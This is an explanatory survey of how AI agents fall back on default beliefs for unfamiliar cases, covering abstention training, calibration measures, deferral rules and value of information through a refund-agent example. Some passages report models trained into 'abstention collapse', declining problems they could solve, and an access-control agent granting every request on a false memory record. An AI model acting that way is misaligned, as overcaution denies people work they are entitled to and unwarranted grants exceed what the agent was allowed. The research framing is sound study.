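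Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026), in *Exactness at Inference*, try to reconcile the two findings. They expect runaway predictions from networks that have unlimited outputs and no normalisation (a step that rescales the signals inside the network). For example, a ReLU network that has learned *x*² between −3 and 3 continues in roughly a straight line beyond 3, so at 6 it predicts about 27 instead of 36, and the error keeps growing. They expect constant predictions when inputs have many dimensions and something limits the outputs.

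Some theory supports the role of normalisation. Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne (2025), in *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation*, prove that one normalising layer anywhere in an infinitely wide network keeps its average prediction within a fixed bound, however distant the input. Without such a layer, some training sets make the predictions grow without limit. But a bounded prediction can still be far from the optimal constant solution, and for a classifier the bound doesn't rule out 100% confidence. Normalisation also can't fully explain the drift, since Kang and colleagues saw the same shrinking signals in networks without it.

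Rocha and colleagues add that the constant may be the more dangerous failure because it looks plausible. Somebody would notice if a refund agent proposed to pay a customer forty million pounds, but probably not if it rated yet another request 90% legitimate.

Designers can try to choose the fallback. Hein and colleagues added noise images to the training data, including some altered to provoke confidence, and penalised confident predictions on them. Average confidence fell from 80% to 26% on images of house numbers, but stayed at 76% on photographs from CIFAR-100, a collection similar to the training data but with different classes. Those photographs look much more like the training data than noise does, and are probably closer to the unfamiliar cases an agent would meet in practice.

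### Making abstention the constant

Instead of fighting the drift, a designer can make use of it. Kang and colleagues set up a test with the ten CIFAR-10 classes in which naming the right class earned 1, naming a wrong one earned −4, and abstaining earned 0. They trained one network to predict the reward for each of the eleven possible actions and had the agent take whichever action had the highest prediction. Any given class is correct for a tenth of the training images, so the average reward for naming it is

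$$0.1 \times 1 + 0.9 \times (-4) = -3.5.$$

As an image becomes less familiar, the predicted reward for each action drifts towards a constant, which is 0 for abstaining. Abstaining then has the highest predicted reward, so the agent abstains without needing a purpose-built detector for unfamiliar images. In tests on pictures of cars, the agent abstained more often as the images became noisier.

They compared the reward predictor with an ordinary classifier that picks the most probable class. Abstaining is never the correct label in the classifier's training data, so the constant its outputs drift toward gives abstention no weight, and it almost never abstained. On four datasets, the two earned similar rewards on familiar images, but the reward predictor earned increasingly more than the classifier as the images became less familiar. The comparison is a little unfair to the classifier. Its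 designer could have made it abstain whenever its highest probability fell below a cut-off, and the drift would then have triggered abstention too. They did test a classifier with such a cut-off, but they tuned it on the unfamiliar images themselves, so it served as an upper limit that no real agent could reach.

The method also depends on what the average training case looks like. Suppose the shop trains a network on its past requests to predict the cost of each action. In those records, approving blindly costs 0.1 × 40 = 4 on average, refusing blindly costs 0.9 × 20 = 18, and asking costs 5. As the predictions for the 100 unfamiliar requests drift towards these averages, the agent would approve all of them, including the 40 that are not legitimate, because approving blindly cost slightly less than asking in the old records.

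### What language models fall back on

A language model gets most of its knowledge from pretraining on a huge body of text, then learns how to respond from fine-tuning on a smaller set of examples. In *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024) studied what Llama 2 7B, a small open model from 2023, does with questions that look ordinary but require facts it never learned.

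Their explanation starts with the fine-tuning examples that the model lacks the knowledge to answer. It can't easily learn to connect those questions with their answers, but it can still reduce its loss by learning what kind of response such questions usually receive. The best it can do is a blind guess fitted to the unfamiliar examples alone:

$$g^* = \arg\min_{g} \sum_{i \in U} \mathcal{L}(g, s_i).$$

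Here *g* is a single guess used for every question, *U* is the set of unfamiliar examples, and *s<sub>i</sub>* is the target answer or reward for example *i*. This is the formula for the optimal constant solution, applied only to the unfamiliar examples. It would be a large improvement for the refund agent, because a model fine-tuned on both kinds of request, with their true outcomes, would fall back on about 60% instead of 90%, much as if the shop had kept a separate record of its odd requests.

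In one experiment, a model answered multiple-choice questions with the letters A to D. Its predictions for unfamiliar test questions approached the distribution of correct answers to the unfamiliar training questions, whether that was an even spread over the four letters or half B and half C.

Another experiment used short trivia questions. The researchers counted a question as unfamiliar if the pretrained model got it wrong in more than six of twelve attempts. A model fine-tuned on the true answers to all questions gave more wrong answers as the test questions became less familiar. A model fine-tuned with "I don't know" as the label for every unfamiliar question said "I don't know" more often instead. To test whether this model had simply picked up the phrase, the researchers also trained a control model with the same number of "I don't know" labels, spread at random over familiar and unfamiliar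 questions. The control model said "I don't know" about equally often however familiar the question was, which shows that the effect depended on which examples had the label.

Rewards can set the fallback too. The researchers next trained the model by reinforcement learning, in which it tries out responses and receives a score for each. A correct answer earned 2 and a wrong one −3. With four options, a blind guess earns on average

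$$0.25 \times 2 + 0.75 \times (-3) = -1.75.$$

When abstaining earned −3, the same as a wrong answer, any chance of being right, however small, made guessing the better policy, and the model increasingly guessed at random as questions became less familiar. When abstaining earned 0, it increasingly abstained. The trivia questions showed the same pattern, even though they offer no list of options and a blind guess is almost certain to be wrong.

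Reinforcement learning on longer texts often uses a second network, called a reward model, to do the scoring, and this network also has a default for unfamiliar inputs. If its training examples include true statements that it can't check, it may learn to give high scores to anything unfamiliar. Kang and colleagues avoided this by training the reward model on texts that Llama 2 had written. Where Llama 2 lacked the facts, those texts were mostly false and had low scores, so the reward model learned to score unfamiliar claims low. With this reward model, 64% of the facts in the main model's biographies were true, compared with 53% under a reward model trained on another system's texts. For plot summaries, the shares were 80% and 54%. An agent that defers to another model therefore also depends on that model's default for unfamiliar inputs.

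### Training a model to say "I don't know"

These studies suggest that abstaining can itself be an agent's default, rather than an alternative to one, if training pairs unfamiliar examples with "I don't know."

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes a default of this kind inside a commercial model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. The researchers found a circuit that is on unless something suppresses it, and that makes the model reply that it has too little information. Internal features that respond to well-known names suppress the circuit. The model therefore answers a question about the basketball player Michael Jordan and declines one about an unknown Michael Batkin. When the researchers activated the "known answer" features artificially, it consistently claimed that Batkin plays chess. The same fault can occur without any interference if the model recognises a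 name but knows nothing else about the person. So a model that abstains by default still makes things up when something unfamiliar looks familiar. (The tracing method captures only a fraction of the model's computation, so other mechanisms may be involved.)

Later work has tried to place the "I don't know" labels more precisely. In *What Models Know, How Well They Know It* (2026), a small model, Llama 3.2-3B, first answers every training question five times, and its knowledge score for a question is the share of correct answers. Fine-tuning then gives full weight to questions with a perfect score and a sixth of that weight to questions with a score of zero. The zero-score questions also get an "I don't know" marker after the correct answer, so the model learns to give its best guess and then disown it. The paper compares this with R-Tuning, an earlier method that sorts questions into known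 and unknown and weights them all equally. On HaluEval, a set of general-knowledge questions, the reported rates work out as follows per 100 questions, with rounding:

| Method | Right, no marker | Right, marker | Wrong, marker | Wrong, no marker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R-Tuning | 15 | 15 | 62 | 7 |
| Knowledge-weighted fine-tuning | 26 | 3 | 39 | 31 |

Knowledge weighting cuts the share of right answers marked as doubtful from half to about a ninth, but it also leaves many more wrong answers unmarked. With knowledge weighting, an agent that acted only on unmarked answers would act on 57% of questions and be right in 46% of those cases. With R-Tuning, it would act on 22% and be right in about two-thirds of them. The paper counts R-Tuning's behaviour as excessive doubt, which is fair for a chatbot, but a shop that loses 40 on each wrong approval might prefer R-Tuning.

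The marker also doesn't transfer reliably to other kinds of ignorance. On SelfAware, a test that mixes answerable and unanswerable questions, the knowledge-weighted model used the marker on 42% of the answerable questions but only 16% of the unanswerable ones. Training had tied the marker to facts the model failed to recall, but a question can be unanswerable for other reasons, such as when nobody knows the answer.

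Reinforcement learning avoids the labelling but can train a model to abstain too often. A common scheme, used by the 2025 method TruthRL, gives a reward of 1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for "I don't know". *TIAR* (2026) points out that this makes abstaining worthwhile whenever the chance of being right is below 50%, and proposes a reward for abstaining that varies with the difficulty of the question. *KARL* (2026) reports that fixed rewards of this kind can lead to "abstention collapse". The usual training algorithm samples several responses to the same question and reinforces those that score above the group's average. Once every response in the group is "I don't know", they all get the same score and the model learns nothing from them.

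Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, studied when rewarding a model for saying "I don't know" makes it stop answering most problems. Before this training, their model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, was right on 70% of the school maths problems it answered. If the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the average reward for answering is 0.70, so their simplest prediction is that the model keeps answering as long as the reward for "I don't know" is lower than that. At some rewards for "I don't know", the trained model still answered at least 60% of new problems. At higher rewards it answered at most 20%, so it must have been declining many problems it could have solved. Training on one problem also changes how the model responds to others, so rewarding it for abstaining on hard problems can make it abstain on easy ones too.

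*Abstention as an Action* (2026) traces the collapse to treating "I don't know" as one more response that competes for reward. Its fix resembles a 2025 method that has the model always answer and state its confidence, then rewards it for both correctness and accurate confidence. The reward for correctness must be the larger. Otherwise, a model that is unsure of an answer could earn more reward by giving one that is certainly wrong and stating zero confidence.

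## How does each choice affect calibration and false confidence?

An agent that falls back on a default builds a different track record from one that asks for help, and the usual calibration measures can make both look better than they are.

### Measuring the gap

The most common measure of how far an agent is from perfect calibration is the expected calibration error (ECE). An evaluator sorts the agent's *n* answers into *M* bins by stated confidence (0 to 10%, 10 to 20% and so on) and computes

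$$\text{ECE}=\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{n_m}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}_m-\text{conf}_m\bigr|.$$

Here *n<sub>m</sub>* is the number of answers in bin *m*, acc<sub>*m*</sub> is the share of them that are right, and conf<sub>*m*</sub> is their average stated confidence.

Suppose the refund agent approves all 1,000 requests and states 90% confidence for each, so every answer falls into the same bin. As before, 870 are legitimate (810 of the 900 familiar requests and 60 of the 100 unfamiliar ones). The ECE is |0.87 − 0.90| = 0.03, or three percentage points. On the unfamiliar requests alone, the gap is 30 points.

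The shop could reduce the ECE from 3 points to zero by having the agent state the base rate, 87%, every time. The agent would be perfectly calibrated on average, but its stated confidence would be the same for a lost parcel as for a concert ticket. It would be 3 points too low on familiar requests and 27 points too high on unfamiliar ones. The ECE would fall to zero only because these errors have opposite signs and cancel within the bin. The average gap, weighted by the number of requests of each kind, would rise from 3 points to 5.4.

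The Brier score doesn't use bins. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 for a legitimate request and 0 for any other, so lower is better. If a share *r* of requests is legitimate and the agent states *p* for all of them, the score is

$$r(1-r)+(p-r)^2.$$

For the unfamiliar requests *r* is 0.6, so the first term is 0.24 whatever the agent states. Stating 90% gives 0.24 + 0.09 = 0.33, stating 50% gives 0.25, and stating 60% gives 0.24. The 90% based on the shop's long record therefore scores worse here than the 50% from the principle of indifference, which uses no record. If more than 70% of the unfamiliar requests were legitimate, 90% would score better than 50%, but an agent with no records of such requests can't know whether that is the case.

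Over all 1,000 requests, an agent that always states 90% confidence has a Brier score of 0.114, and one that always states 87% scores 0.113. An agent that states 90% for familiar requests and 60% for unfamiliar ones scores 0.105. The last two agents both have an ECE of zero, so their scores differ only because the last one distinguishes familiar requests from unfamiliar ones, an ability statisticians call resolution. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) warns that the Brier score mixes calibration with resolution, so a better score doesn't prove better calibration.

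### Calibration within groups

A stricter test asks whether the agent is calibrated on each kind of case separately. Nalisnick, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration*, start from a rule Φ that sorts cases into groups. A predictor *f* is calibrated with respect to Φ if

$$f(x)=\Pr\bigl(Y=1 \mid \Phi(x)\bigr),$$

that is, if it gives each case the average rate of its group. With a single group for everything, this is the base-rate predictor, the weakest form of calibration. With a separate group for every distinguishable case, it is the best prediction that anyone could make from the same information. Sorting refund requests into familiar and unfamiliar lies between the two and requires 90% for one group and 60% for the other. Choosing Φ is the reference-class problem again. "Multicalibration" reduces the dependence on one choice by requiring calibration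 on many groups at once, even if they overlap, such as event tickets, bundles and partial returns.

Language models commonly make errors that cancel in the overall figure. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) asked eleven models to guess a person's age at death from the person's sex and an age they had already reached, and to state how likely the guess was to fall within a certain number of years of the truth. For a margin of one year, the models stated 34% on average when the actual chance was about 10%. For a margin of twenty years, they stated about 81% when it was 92%. Their confidence rose as the task got easier, but not by enough. The five reasoning models were much better calibrated, with an average ECE of 0.037 compared with 0.150 for the six chat models.

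Calibration can also differ by language. *Beyond the Final Layer* (2025) found that LLaMA3, a model trained mainly for English, was well calibrated only in English. Confidence errors can also differ between steps of a task, and combining the steps can hide errors in opposite directions. In a question-answering agent that Lin and colleagues tested, confidence in eventual success was 17 points too low at the first step and 32 points too high at the sixth, while the expected calibration error (ECE) over all steps was 0.125. A correction fitted to all steps together reduced the ECE to 0.028, but the worst error at any step with enough data only fell from 0.29 to 0.26.

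These comparisons require someone to name the groups first, whereas *Discovery of Hidden Miscalibration Regimes* (Kobalczyk and van der Schaar, 2026) presents a method that searches for them. It learns which inputs have similar calibration errors, then averages the errors among neighbours. In an artificial dataset with three clusters, one overconfident, one underconfident and one accurate, the overall results looked almost perfectly calibrated, but the method recovered the hidden errors with a correlation of 0.95. Across twelve language models and four benchmarks, it found groups with hidden calibration errors in many settings, though not all. *MCGrad* (Tax, Haimovich and colleagues, 2025) describes a related method that calibrates subgroups without being given a list of them, and hundreds of models in use at Meta now include it.

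Unfamiliar cases are the hardest for any of these methods. Averaging over neighbours requires neighbours with known outcomes, and an unfamiliar input has few. If the shop had checked only ten unfamiliar requests, its estimate of the share that were legitimate would have a standard error of about 15 percentage points. Lin and colleagues point out that the ECE is also biased upwards in small groups. They recommend reporting the signed gap as well (average confidence minus the share of successes), which needs fewer cases and shows whether confidence is too high or too low.

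### When the inputs change

The refund agent's 90% was perfectly calibrated for the requests it came from. Tests on image classifiers show that this kind of calibration often fails to carry over to different data. Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025), in *Beyond Overconfidence*, compared three older and three newer designs on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and on 97 altered or newly collected versions of it. Changing the images generally raised confidence relative to accuracy. The older designs became more overconfident as the alterations grew more severe. The newer designs were underconfident on the original images, so the same shift often brought their confidence closer to their accuracy. On one newly collected set, the newer designs' expected calibration error (ECE) fell by 0.022 to 0.037, while that of the older designs rose by 0.016 to 0.051.

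The newer designs were thus well calibrated on changed images partly because their excess caution offset the error that the change introduced, so correcting the caution could make their calibration on those images worse. A standard correction called temperature scaling rescales a model's confidence to fit a set of familiar examples. It cut the ECE of ConvNeXt, a newer design, from 0.094 to 0.016 on familiar photographs. But it raised the ECE of EVA, another newer design, by up to 0.034 on heavily degraded images, presumably because it removed the caution that had been compensating for the change.

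Language models' calibration can partly transfer to new subjects. *CALIBER* (2026) trained models on mathematics problems to state their confidence before and after reasoning, and their calibration also improved on science and trivia questions, though gaps remained. *CALIBER* also argues that the models weren't just giving their average accuracy as their confidence on every question. This matters because doing so can lower a model's expected calibration error (ECE) even if the model hasn't learned which of its answers are more likely to be right.

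### What asking does to the record

Now suppose the refund agent asks a manager about the 100 unfamiliar requests and approves the other 900 at 90% confidence. It is right on 810 of the 900, so its ECE is zero and its accuracy has risen from 87% to 90%. The agent still has no information about concert tickets. Its record improved because its answers to the unfamiliar requests, 60 right and 40 wrong, are no longer counted.

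*Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering* (2026) reports coverage beside risk, which is the share of errors among the answers the agent gives. The paper also computes the ECE only over those answers. Under this convention, an agent can look better and better by declining whatever it finds hard. Suppose 300 of the familiar requests concern parcels that the courier admits losing, and 297 of them are legitimate. An agent that answers only those, at 99% confidence, has the best accuracy of the three:

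| Agent | Coverage | Accuracy of its answers | ECE | Right answers it gives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers everything at 90% | 100% | 87% | 0.03 | 870 |
| Asks about unfamiliar requests | 90% | 90% | 0 | 810 |
| Answers only admitted losses | 30% | 99% | 0 | 297 |

Without its coverage, an accuracy figure could describe any of these policies, so *Trust but Verify* (2026) treats accuracy at a given coverage as the quantity to compare. Evaluators usually plot this as a curve by varying the confidence threshold and recording accuracy and coverage at each setting. The curve is unreliable where the agent answers very little, and *Explicit Abstention Knobs* advises against interpreting error rates based on fewer than 50 answers.

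*Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* distinguishes between learning a more informative confidence score, calibrating that score, and setting a threshold for giving an answer. An agent's record can improve without showing which of these changed. The agent that asks for help has changed only which requests it answers. If an evaluator had it record answers to the 100 requests it did not answer, it might still assign them 90% confidence. This is worth checking in any agent that might later have to work without a supervisor.

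An agent that can ask for help also depends more on the rule that decides who answers. Nalisnick and colleagues prove that, when each case goes to either a model or a person, the team makes the fewest possible errors only if this rule can identify the cases where the person is better. That may be impossible if the person has information that isn't available to the rule. Suppose the agent is right about a certain kind of request 90% of the time. The manager is right 97% of the time when she knows the promoter and 75% when she doesn't, and she knows the promoter in half of the requests. Her average is 86%, so a rule based only on the refund form would never send her these requests, although she would do better than the agent on the half where she knows the promoter.

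### How a default loses its origin

Other parts of a system also act on an agent's estimates, but they often receive only the decision. *Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes how tool calls, search queries and form fields leave out the agent's doubts. A nearly undecided agent and a certain one can send the same instruction to pay. The next component treats a complete, well-formed instruction as more reliable than it is, which the paper calls confidence laundering. Passing on a signal of uncertainty reduced the later component's overconfidence for every model tested.

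The refund agent would need to pass on more than its confidence figure. It reports 90% confidence for both the lost parcel, where hundreds of similar cases support the figure, and the concert ticket, where none do. Shi and colleagues argue that a single number may show that a decision is risky but not why, so the next component can't choose the right remedy. They propose passing along part of the model's internal state, which people would find hard to read. A refund system could simply attach a note that no similar case was on record.

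Losing track of a belief's origin can also corrupt the default. If the shop's software records every approved request as legitimate, the 100 unfamiliar approvals bring the batch's recorded total to 910 legitimate requests out of 1,000, which slightly raises the agent's next default. Event tickets, which had no history, now appear to have a perfect one, so the agent judges the next concert request by a "learned" belief that no observation supports.

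Commercial memory software for language-model agents can produce the same false confidence even when no decision is involved. In *Manufactured Confidence*, Kwon (2026) tested two products, mem0 and LangMem, which condense conversations into stored facts. The software turned a passing remark that a user had noted Alice's promotion to administrator into a flat statement that she was an administrator. An agent controlling access then granted every request that the false record would have authorised. A comparison system that stored the conversation word for word kept the tentative phrasing.

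Condensed memories are also hard to correct. *Reclaim Evaluation* (Kwon, 2026) planted a false premise, that the pens in an order came to $27, which led to a wrong total of $55. When a model's memory kept only the total, pointing out the error with the pens didn't help, because the model no longer had the quantities and prices to work from. Four of the eight models tested repeated the wrong total, though they abstained when their memory was empty. The other four usually declined to answer in both cases, but when they had to fill in a form with no option to abstain, they entered the wrong value from memory between 72% and 100% of the time.

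People also lose track of where an estimate came from. In *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration*, Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026) showed 210 participants recordings of puzzle games in which an AI system placed pieces that it could see but the participants couldn't. When participants had only the system's usual messages, they accepted 78% of the wrong placements and couldn't tell them from the correct ones.

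### Does labelling the default help?

Several designs record where each belief came from. *Agent-BRACE* (2026) has an agent mark each belief on a scale from "confirmed", for what it has just observed, to "unknown", for no evidence. *Agent Zero Memory* (2026) stores sourced facts separately from inferences. Such designs are still unusual, and the survey *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) describes the tracing of memories to their sources as underdeveloped.

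Evidence that later steps respond sensibly to labels is mixed. When Kwon added an "unverified" tag to the false record about Alice, five models still granted between 28% and 52% of all requests, compared with 72% without the tag. An instruction not to trust the record stopped the wrong approvals, but the models then passed every decision to a person, even when the record was correct. Tentative wording in the record itself worked better, and wrong approvals almost disappeared when the sentence included "recorded but never verified". A second source helped most. Three models that could also consult a staff directory made the right decision every time without passing any to a person, though Kwon had made sure that the directory was correct.

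Poelitz and colleagues found that human readers also need well-placed warnings. When the system described the piece precisely and expressed doubt on exactly the turns the researchers knew to be wrong, participants accepted only 36% of wrong placements but still accepted 74% of correct ones. When the warnings were instead based on the system's own uncertainty, they were so poorly targeted that they could do more harm than good.

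Unlike a general expression of doubt, a "default" label doesn't require the agent to guess whether it is wrong. The agent only has to record that no learned belief applied. That is easy for an agent that searches a list of rules, but harder for a neural network, whose output may drift towards a constant value without a failed search to record.

Labeling the 90% as a default still leaves it 30 points too high. But the label lets the shop keep the separate record of unfamiliar requests that would bring the default down to about 60%. If the agent simply pays those requests, nobody has a reason to check how they turned out. When the agent asks, the manager's answers start to provide that information, as long as the shop stores them and the manager is usually right.

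## When is asking better than acting on the default?

Asking always imposes some burden, while acting on a default does harm only when it leads to a mistake. An agent that knows the size of both can calculate how confident it must be to act without asking. The calculation is easy, but it relies on the agent's own confidence, which in an unfamiliar situation may reflect only the default prior.

### Chow's rule

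Suppose a wrong answer costs 1, a right answer costs nothing, and abstaining costs *c*. If the agent answers, it should give the answer it thinks most probable. Let *p*<sub>max</sub> be that answer's probability. The expected cost of answering is then 1 − *p*<sub>max</sub>, so the agent should abstain when 1 − *p*<sub>max</sub> is greater than *c*, which is the same as

$$p_{\max} < 1-c.$$

If the penalty for abstaining is a tenth of the penalty for an error, the agent should answer only when it is at least 90% sure. If it is half and there are only two possible answers, the agent should never abstain, because one of them always has a probability of at least 50%. *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (Mozannar and Sontag, 2020) traces this line of work to C. K. Chow, who studied the trade-off between accuracy and abstention in 1970.

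The rule also links abstentions to errors. If the agent lowers *c* slightly, it declines extra cases where its chance of error is about *c*. Declining 100 more cases at a 10% chance of error should prevent ten errors. If its probabilities are right, an agent could estimate its error rate from how often it abstains at each threshold, without checking any answers. But if the 100 extra cases were the unfamiliar refund requests, declining them would prevent 40 errors instead of ten.

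### What the refund agent should do

Approving an illegitimate request costs the shop 40, refusing a legitimate one costs 20, and asking a manager who is always right costs 5. If *p* is the probability that a request is legitimate, the expected cost is 40(1 − *p*) for approving and 20*p* for refusing. The agent should therefore approve when *p* is above 0.875, refuse when *p* is below 0.25, and ask when *p* is between those values.

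The default prior of 0.90 is just above the upper threshold, so the agent approves the concert ticket and the other 99 unfamiliar requests. The table gives the expected cost of each policy for all 100 requests, depending on how many are legitimate. The last row is for a manager who is right 90% of the time.

| Policy for 100 unfamiliar requests | 60% legitimate | 90% legitimate | 95% legitimate |
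|---|---|---|---|
| Approve all | 1,600 | 400 | 200 |
| Refuse all | 1,200 | 1,800 | 1,900 |
| Ask a perfect manager | 500 | 500 | 500 |
| Ask a manager who is right 90% of the time | 780 | 720 | 710 |

At the true rate of 60%, acting on the default costs the shop 1,100 more than asking, and is even worse than refusing everyone. If the default had been accurate for these requests, approving them would have saved 100 compared with asking. The agent therefore applied the rule correctly, but used an inaccurate rate.

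*Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that Chow's rule does not give the best trade-off between errors and abstentions when the estimated probabilities are inaccurate. It proposes a separate threshold for each class of data. The shop could similarly require 95% confidence for any request that matches no learned belief. The default of 90% would fall below that threshold, so the agent would always ask about such requests. The agent would not need a better estimate of *p*, but it would have to recognize that a request is unfamiliar.

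### When the supervisor can be wrong

A fallible manager costs the shop her fee plus her share of mistakes. If she is right with probability *a* on both legitimate and illegitimate requests, the expected cost of asking her is

$$5+(1-a)\,\bigl[40(1-p)+20p\bigr].$$

For *a* = 0.9 this comes to 9 − 2*p*. Approving then beats asking when *p* is above about 0.816 instead of 0.875, and refusing beats asking when *p* is below about 0.41 instead of 0.25. On the unfamiliar requests, asking costs 780, which is still less than half the cost of approving them all. If the manager were right only 75% of the time, asking would cost 1,200, the same as refusing them all. If she were right less than about 69% of the time, asking her would not be the best choice for any value of *p*.

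The figure that matters is her accuracy on unfamiliar requests, and the shop probably knows only her accuracy on ordinary ones.

Mozannar and Sontag state the general rule for "learning to defer", in which a system learns from examples when to pass a case to an expert. For each input *x*, it should defer when the expert's expected loss, plus any charge for asking, is no greater than its own. If all errors cost 1 and asking costs *c*(*x*), that means deferring when

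$$\Pr(M=Y \mid x)-c(x)\ \ge\ \max_y \Pr(Y=y\mid x),$$

where *Y* is the right answer and *M* is the expert's. Chow's rule is the special case where the expert is always right and the charge is constant.

The right-hand side is the highest accuracy possible from *x* alone, so an expert can beat it only by knowing something that isn't in *x*, as the manager does if she knows the promoter. Nalisnick and colleagues conclude from this that the more fine-grained the expert's knowledge is, the more detail the deferral rule needs to predict when the expert will be right, and that a rule with enough detail may make the expert unnecessary.

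### Learning when to defer

Mozannar and Sontag argue that training a classifier first and adding a rule for deferring to an expert afterwards can waste the classifier's limited capacity. They imagine two groups of cases and a classifier that can only draw a straight line. A line works well for the smaller group, but no line separates the classes in the larger one. The expert handles the larger group perfectly. A classifier trained on all the cases has to fit both groups and probably fits neither. Training the classifier and the deferral rule together lets the system leave the larger group to the expert and fit the line to the smaller one.

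Their method adds "defer" to the list of possible answers. The network gives each answer *y* a score *s<sub>y</sub>*, and gives deferral a score *s*<sub>⊥</sub>, with all the scores adding up to 1. For a training case with right answer *y* and expert's answer *m*, the loss is

$$-\log s_y-\mathbf{1}[m=y]\,\log s_{\perp}.$$

The second term counts only if the expert was right, so training raises the deferral score on the kinds of cases the expert handles well. Suppose a request is 60% likely to be legitimate and the manager is right about such requests 90% of the time. The best scores are 0.6/1.9 = 0.32 for approving, 0.4/1.9 = 0.21 for refusing and 0.9/1.9 = 0.47 for deferring, so the system defers. (This version treats all errors as equal and asking as free, though Mozannar and Sontag also give one for general costs.)

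A network flexible enough to represent any function would provably reach the optimal rule by minimising this loss. Real networks are limited to a smaller family of models, *H*. According to *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025), the loss and its early extensions to several experts lack realizable *H*-consistency, so training with them may fail to find an error-free system even when *H* contains one. *Budgeted Multiple-Expert Deferral* (2025) addresses a more practical problem, that experts also charge for the answers used to train the deferral rule.

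An agent that learns on the job faces another difficulty, which *A Query Is Not a Commitment* (Montreuil, Carlier et al., 2026) illustrates with a weather model that always forecasts too high. Suppose the model is exactly 4 degrees too high every day, so its squared error is 16, while the agent's own forecasts have an average squared error of 9. If asking the model adds a fee of 1, using its forecast unchanged gives a total loss of 17, which is worse than the agent's 9. But if the agent subtracts the 4 degrees, its only loss is the fee. It can learn this correction only by asking, and its early corrections will be poor. If it judges the model by those early results, it may stop asking before it has learned how to use the answers.

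Montreuil and colleagues' algorithm gives each expert a bonus in case its corrected answers are better than they look so far. They prove that, over *T* rounds, the total excess cost compared with an ideal policy grows no faster than √*T* log(*T* + 1), so the average excess per round shrinks towards zero. On four test streams, the algorithm had lower total costs than seven methods that used the experts' answers unchanged. The proof assumes that the agent learns the true outcome in every round, whether it asked or not. A weather forecaster learns it a day later, but the shop may never find out whether a refund it paid was deserved.

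All these systems use cases the expert has answered to learn when to defer, so applying the deferral rule to a kind of request that neither the agent nor the manager has seen is also extrapolation.

### Does a less certain default lead to more questions?

An agent could admit that its 90% is shaky. Suppose it gives a 1/7 chance that only 60% of the new kind of request are legitimate, and a 6/7 chance that 95% are. The average is still 90%. Approving one request then has an expected cost of

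$$\tfrac{1}{7}\times 16+\tfrac{6}{7}\times 2=4,$$

exactly what it costs an agent that is certain the rate is 90%. Both agents approve. The spread makes no difference because the expected cost is a straight-line function of *p*, so only the mean of *p* counts. Howard (1988), in *Uncertainty about Probability*, states the general principle: a decision made without further information must use the mean. A Gaussian process that reports a wide spread far from its data therefore gains nothing from it in a one-off decision of this kind.

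The spread starts to matter when the agent expects more requests of the same kind. If it approves 100 of them, the expected cost is 400. If someone told it the true rate beforehand, it would ask about all of them at a rate of 60%, for 500, and approve all of them at 95%, for 200. The expected cost would be

$$\tfrac{1}{7}\times 500+\tfrac{6}{7}\times 200\approx 243,$$

a saving of about 157. An agent that was certain of the 90% would see no saving at all, since it thinks it already knows the rate.

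Nobody can tell the shop the rate of legitimate requests, but the manager's answers are evidence about it. Suppose she is always right, and the agent asks her about the first request at a cost of 5, compared with an expected cost of 4 for approving it. There is a 10% chance that the request is illegitimate. If it is, the probability that the rate is 60% rises from 1/7 to 4/7, and the agent's estimate for the next request falls from 90% to 75%, so it should ask again. If the first request is legitimate, the estimate rises to about 92% and the agent can approve the rest. Asking once and then settling on one policy for the other 99 requests has an expected total cost of 351.5. Asking about the first ten before settling reduces that to about 295, which achieves about two-thirds of the possible saving. In this example, asking the first question lowers the expected total cost if the agent expects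 at least three more such requests.

Howard makes the same point about nuclear power plants. If engineers are unsure how reliable a design is, the failure of one plant should make them think another failure is more likely, sometimes much more likely.

The spread of the agent's belief can matter even if the agent learns nothing between requests. *The Need for Second-order Probability Distributions Under Repeated Trials with Nonlinear Utilities* (Myers, 1993) considers an agent that must commit to one action for a whole series, when large losses are disproportionately harmful. If the shop knows that the rate is 90%, approving 100 requests will cost 400, give or take about 120. With the less certain belief, the expected cost is also 400, but there is about a 14% chance that the actual cost exceeds 1,000, which matters if a loss of 1,000 would bankrupt the shop.

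### What an answer is worth

The value of information is the amount by which the agent expects an answer to improve its decision. If *V*(*b*) is the expected benefit of the best action under belief *b*, and *b<sub>y</sub>* is the agent's belief after hearing answer *y*, then

$$\text{VoI}=\sum_y \Pr(y)\,V(b_y)-V(b).$$

The agent should ask when the expected benefit of an answer outweighs the burden of asking. An answer has no benefit if the agent would do the same thing whatever it heard. *Proactive Service Agents* (2026) adds that an answer can matter without changing the agent's beliefs, since it may give the agent permission to act.

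*Weight or the Value of Knowledge* (Ramsey, 1990), a note published sixty years after Ramsey's death, contains an early proof that free information never lowers the expected benefit. The best available benefit, plotted against *p*, sags in the middle because a middling probability is the hardest to act on. An answer moves *p* up or down but leaves it the same on average, and on a sagging curve the average of two points lies on or above the curve between them. For the refund agent, the expected cost is 4 at *p* = 0.9. A perfect answer moves *p* to 1 or 0, where the expected cost is zero, so the answer is worth 4. Knowing only the rate for this kind of request would be worth 1.57 per request, or 157 over a hundred. Howard shows in general that learning what will happen is worth at least as much as learning its probability.

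The calculation is less reliable in unfamiliar situations because the agent works out the value of help from the same belief that it needs help with. If the agent is overconfident in that belief, it undervalues help. Here, it values the answer at 4 and the price of asking is 5, so it doesn't ask. At the true rate of 60%, the answer would save 16 compared with approving.

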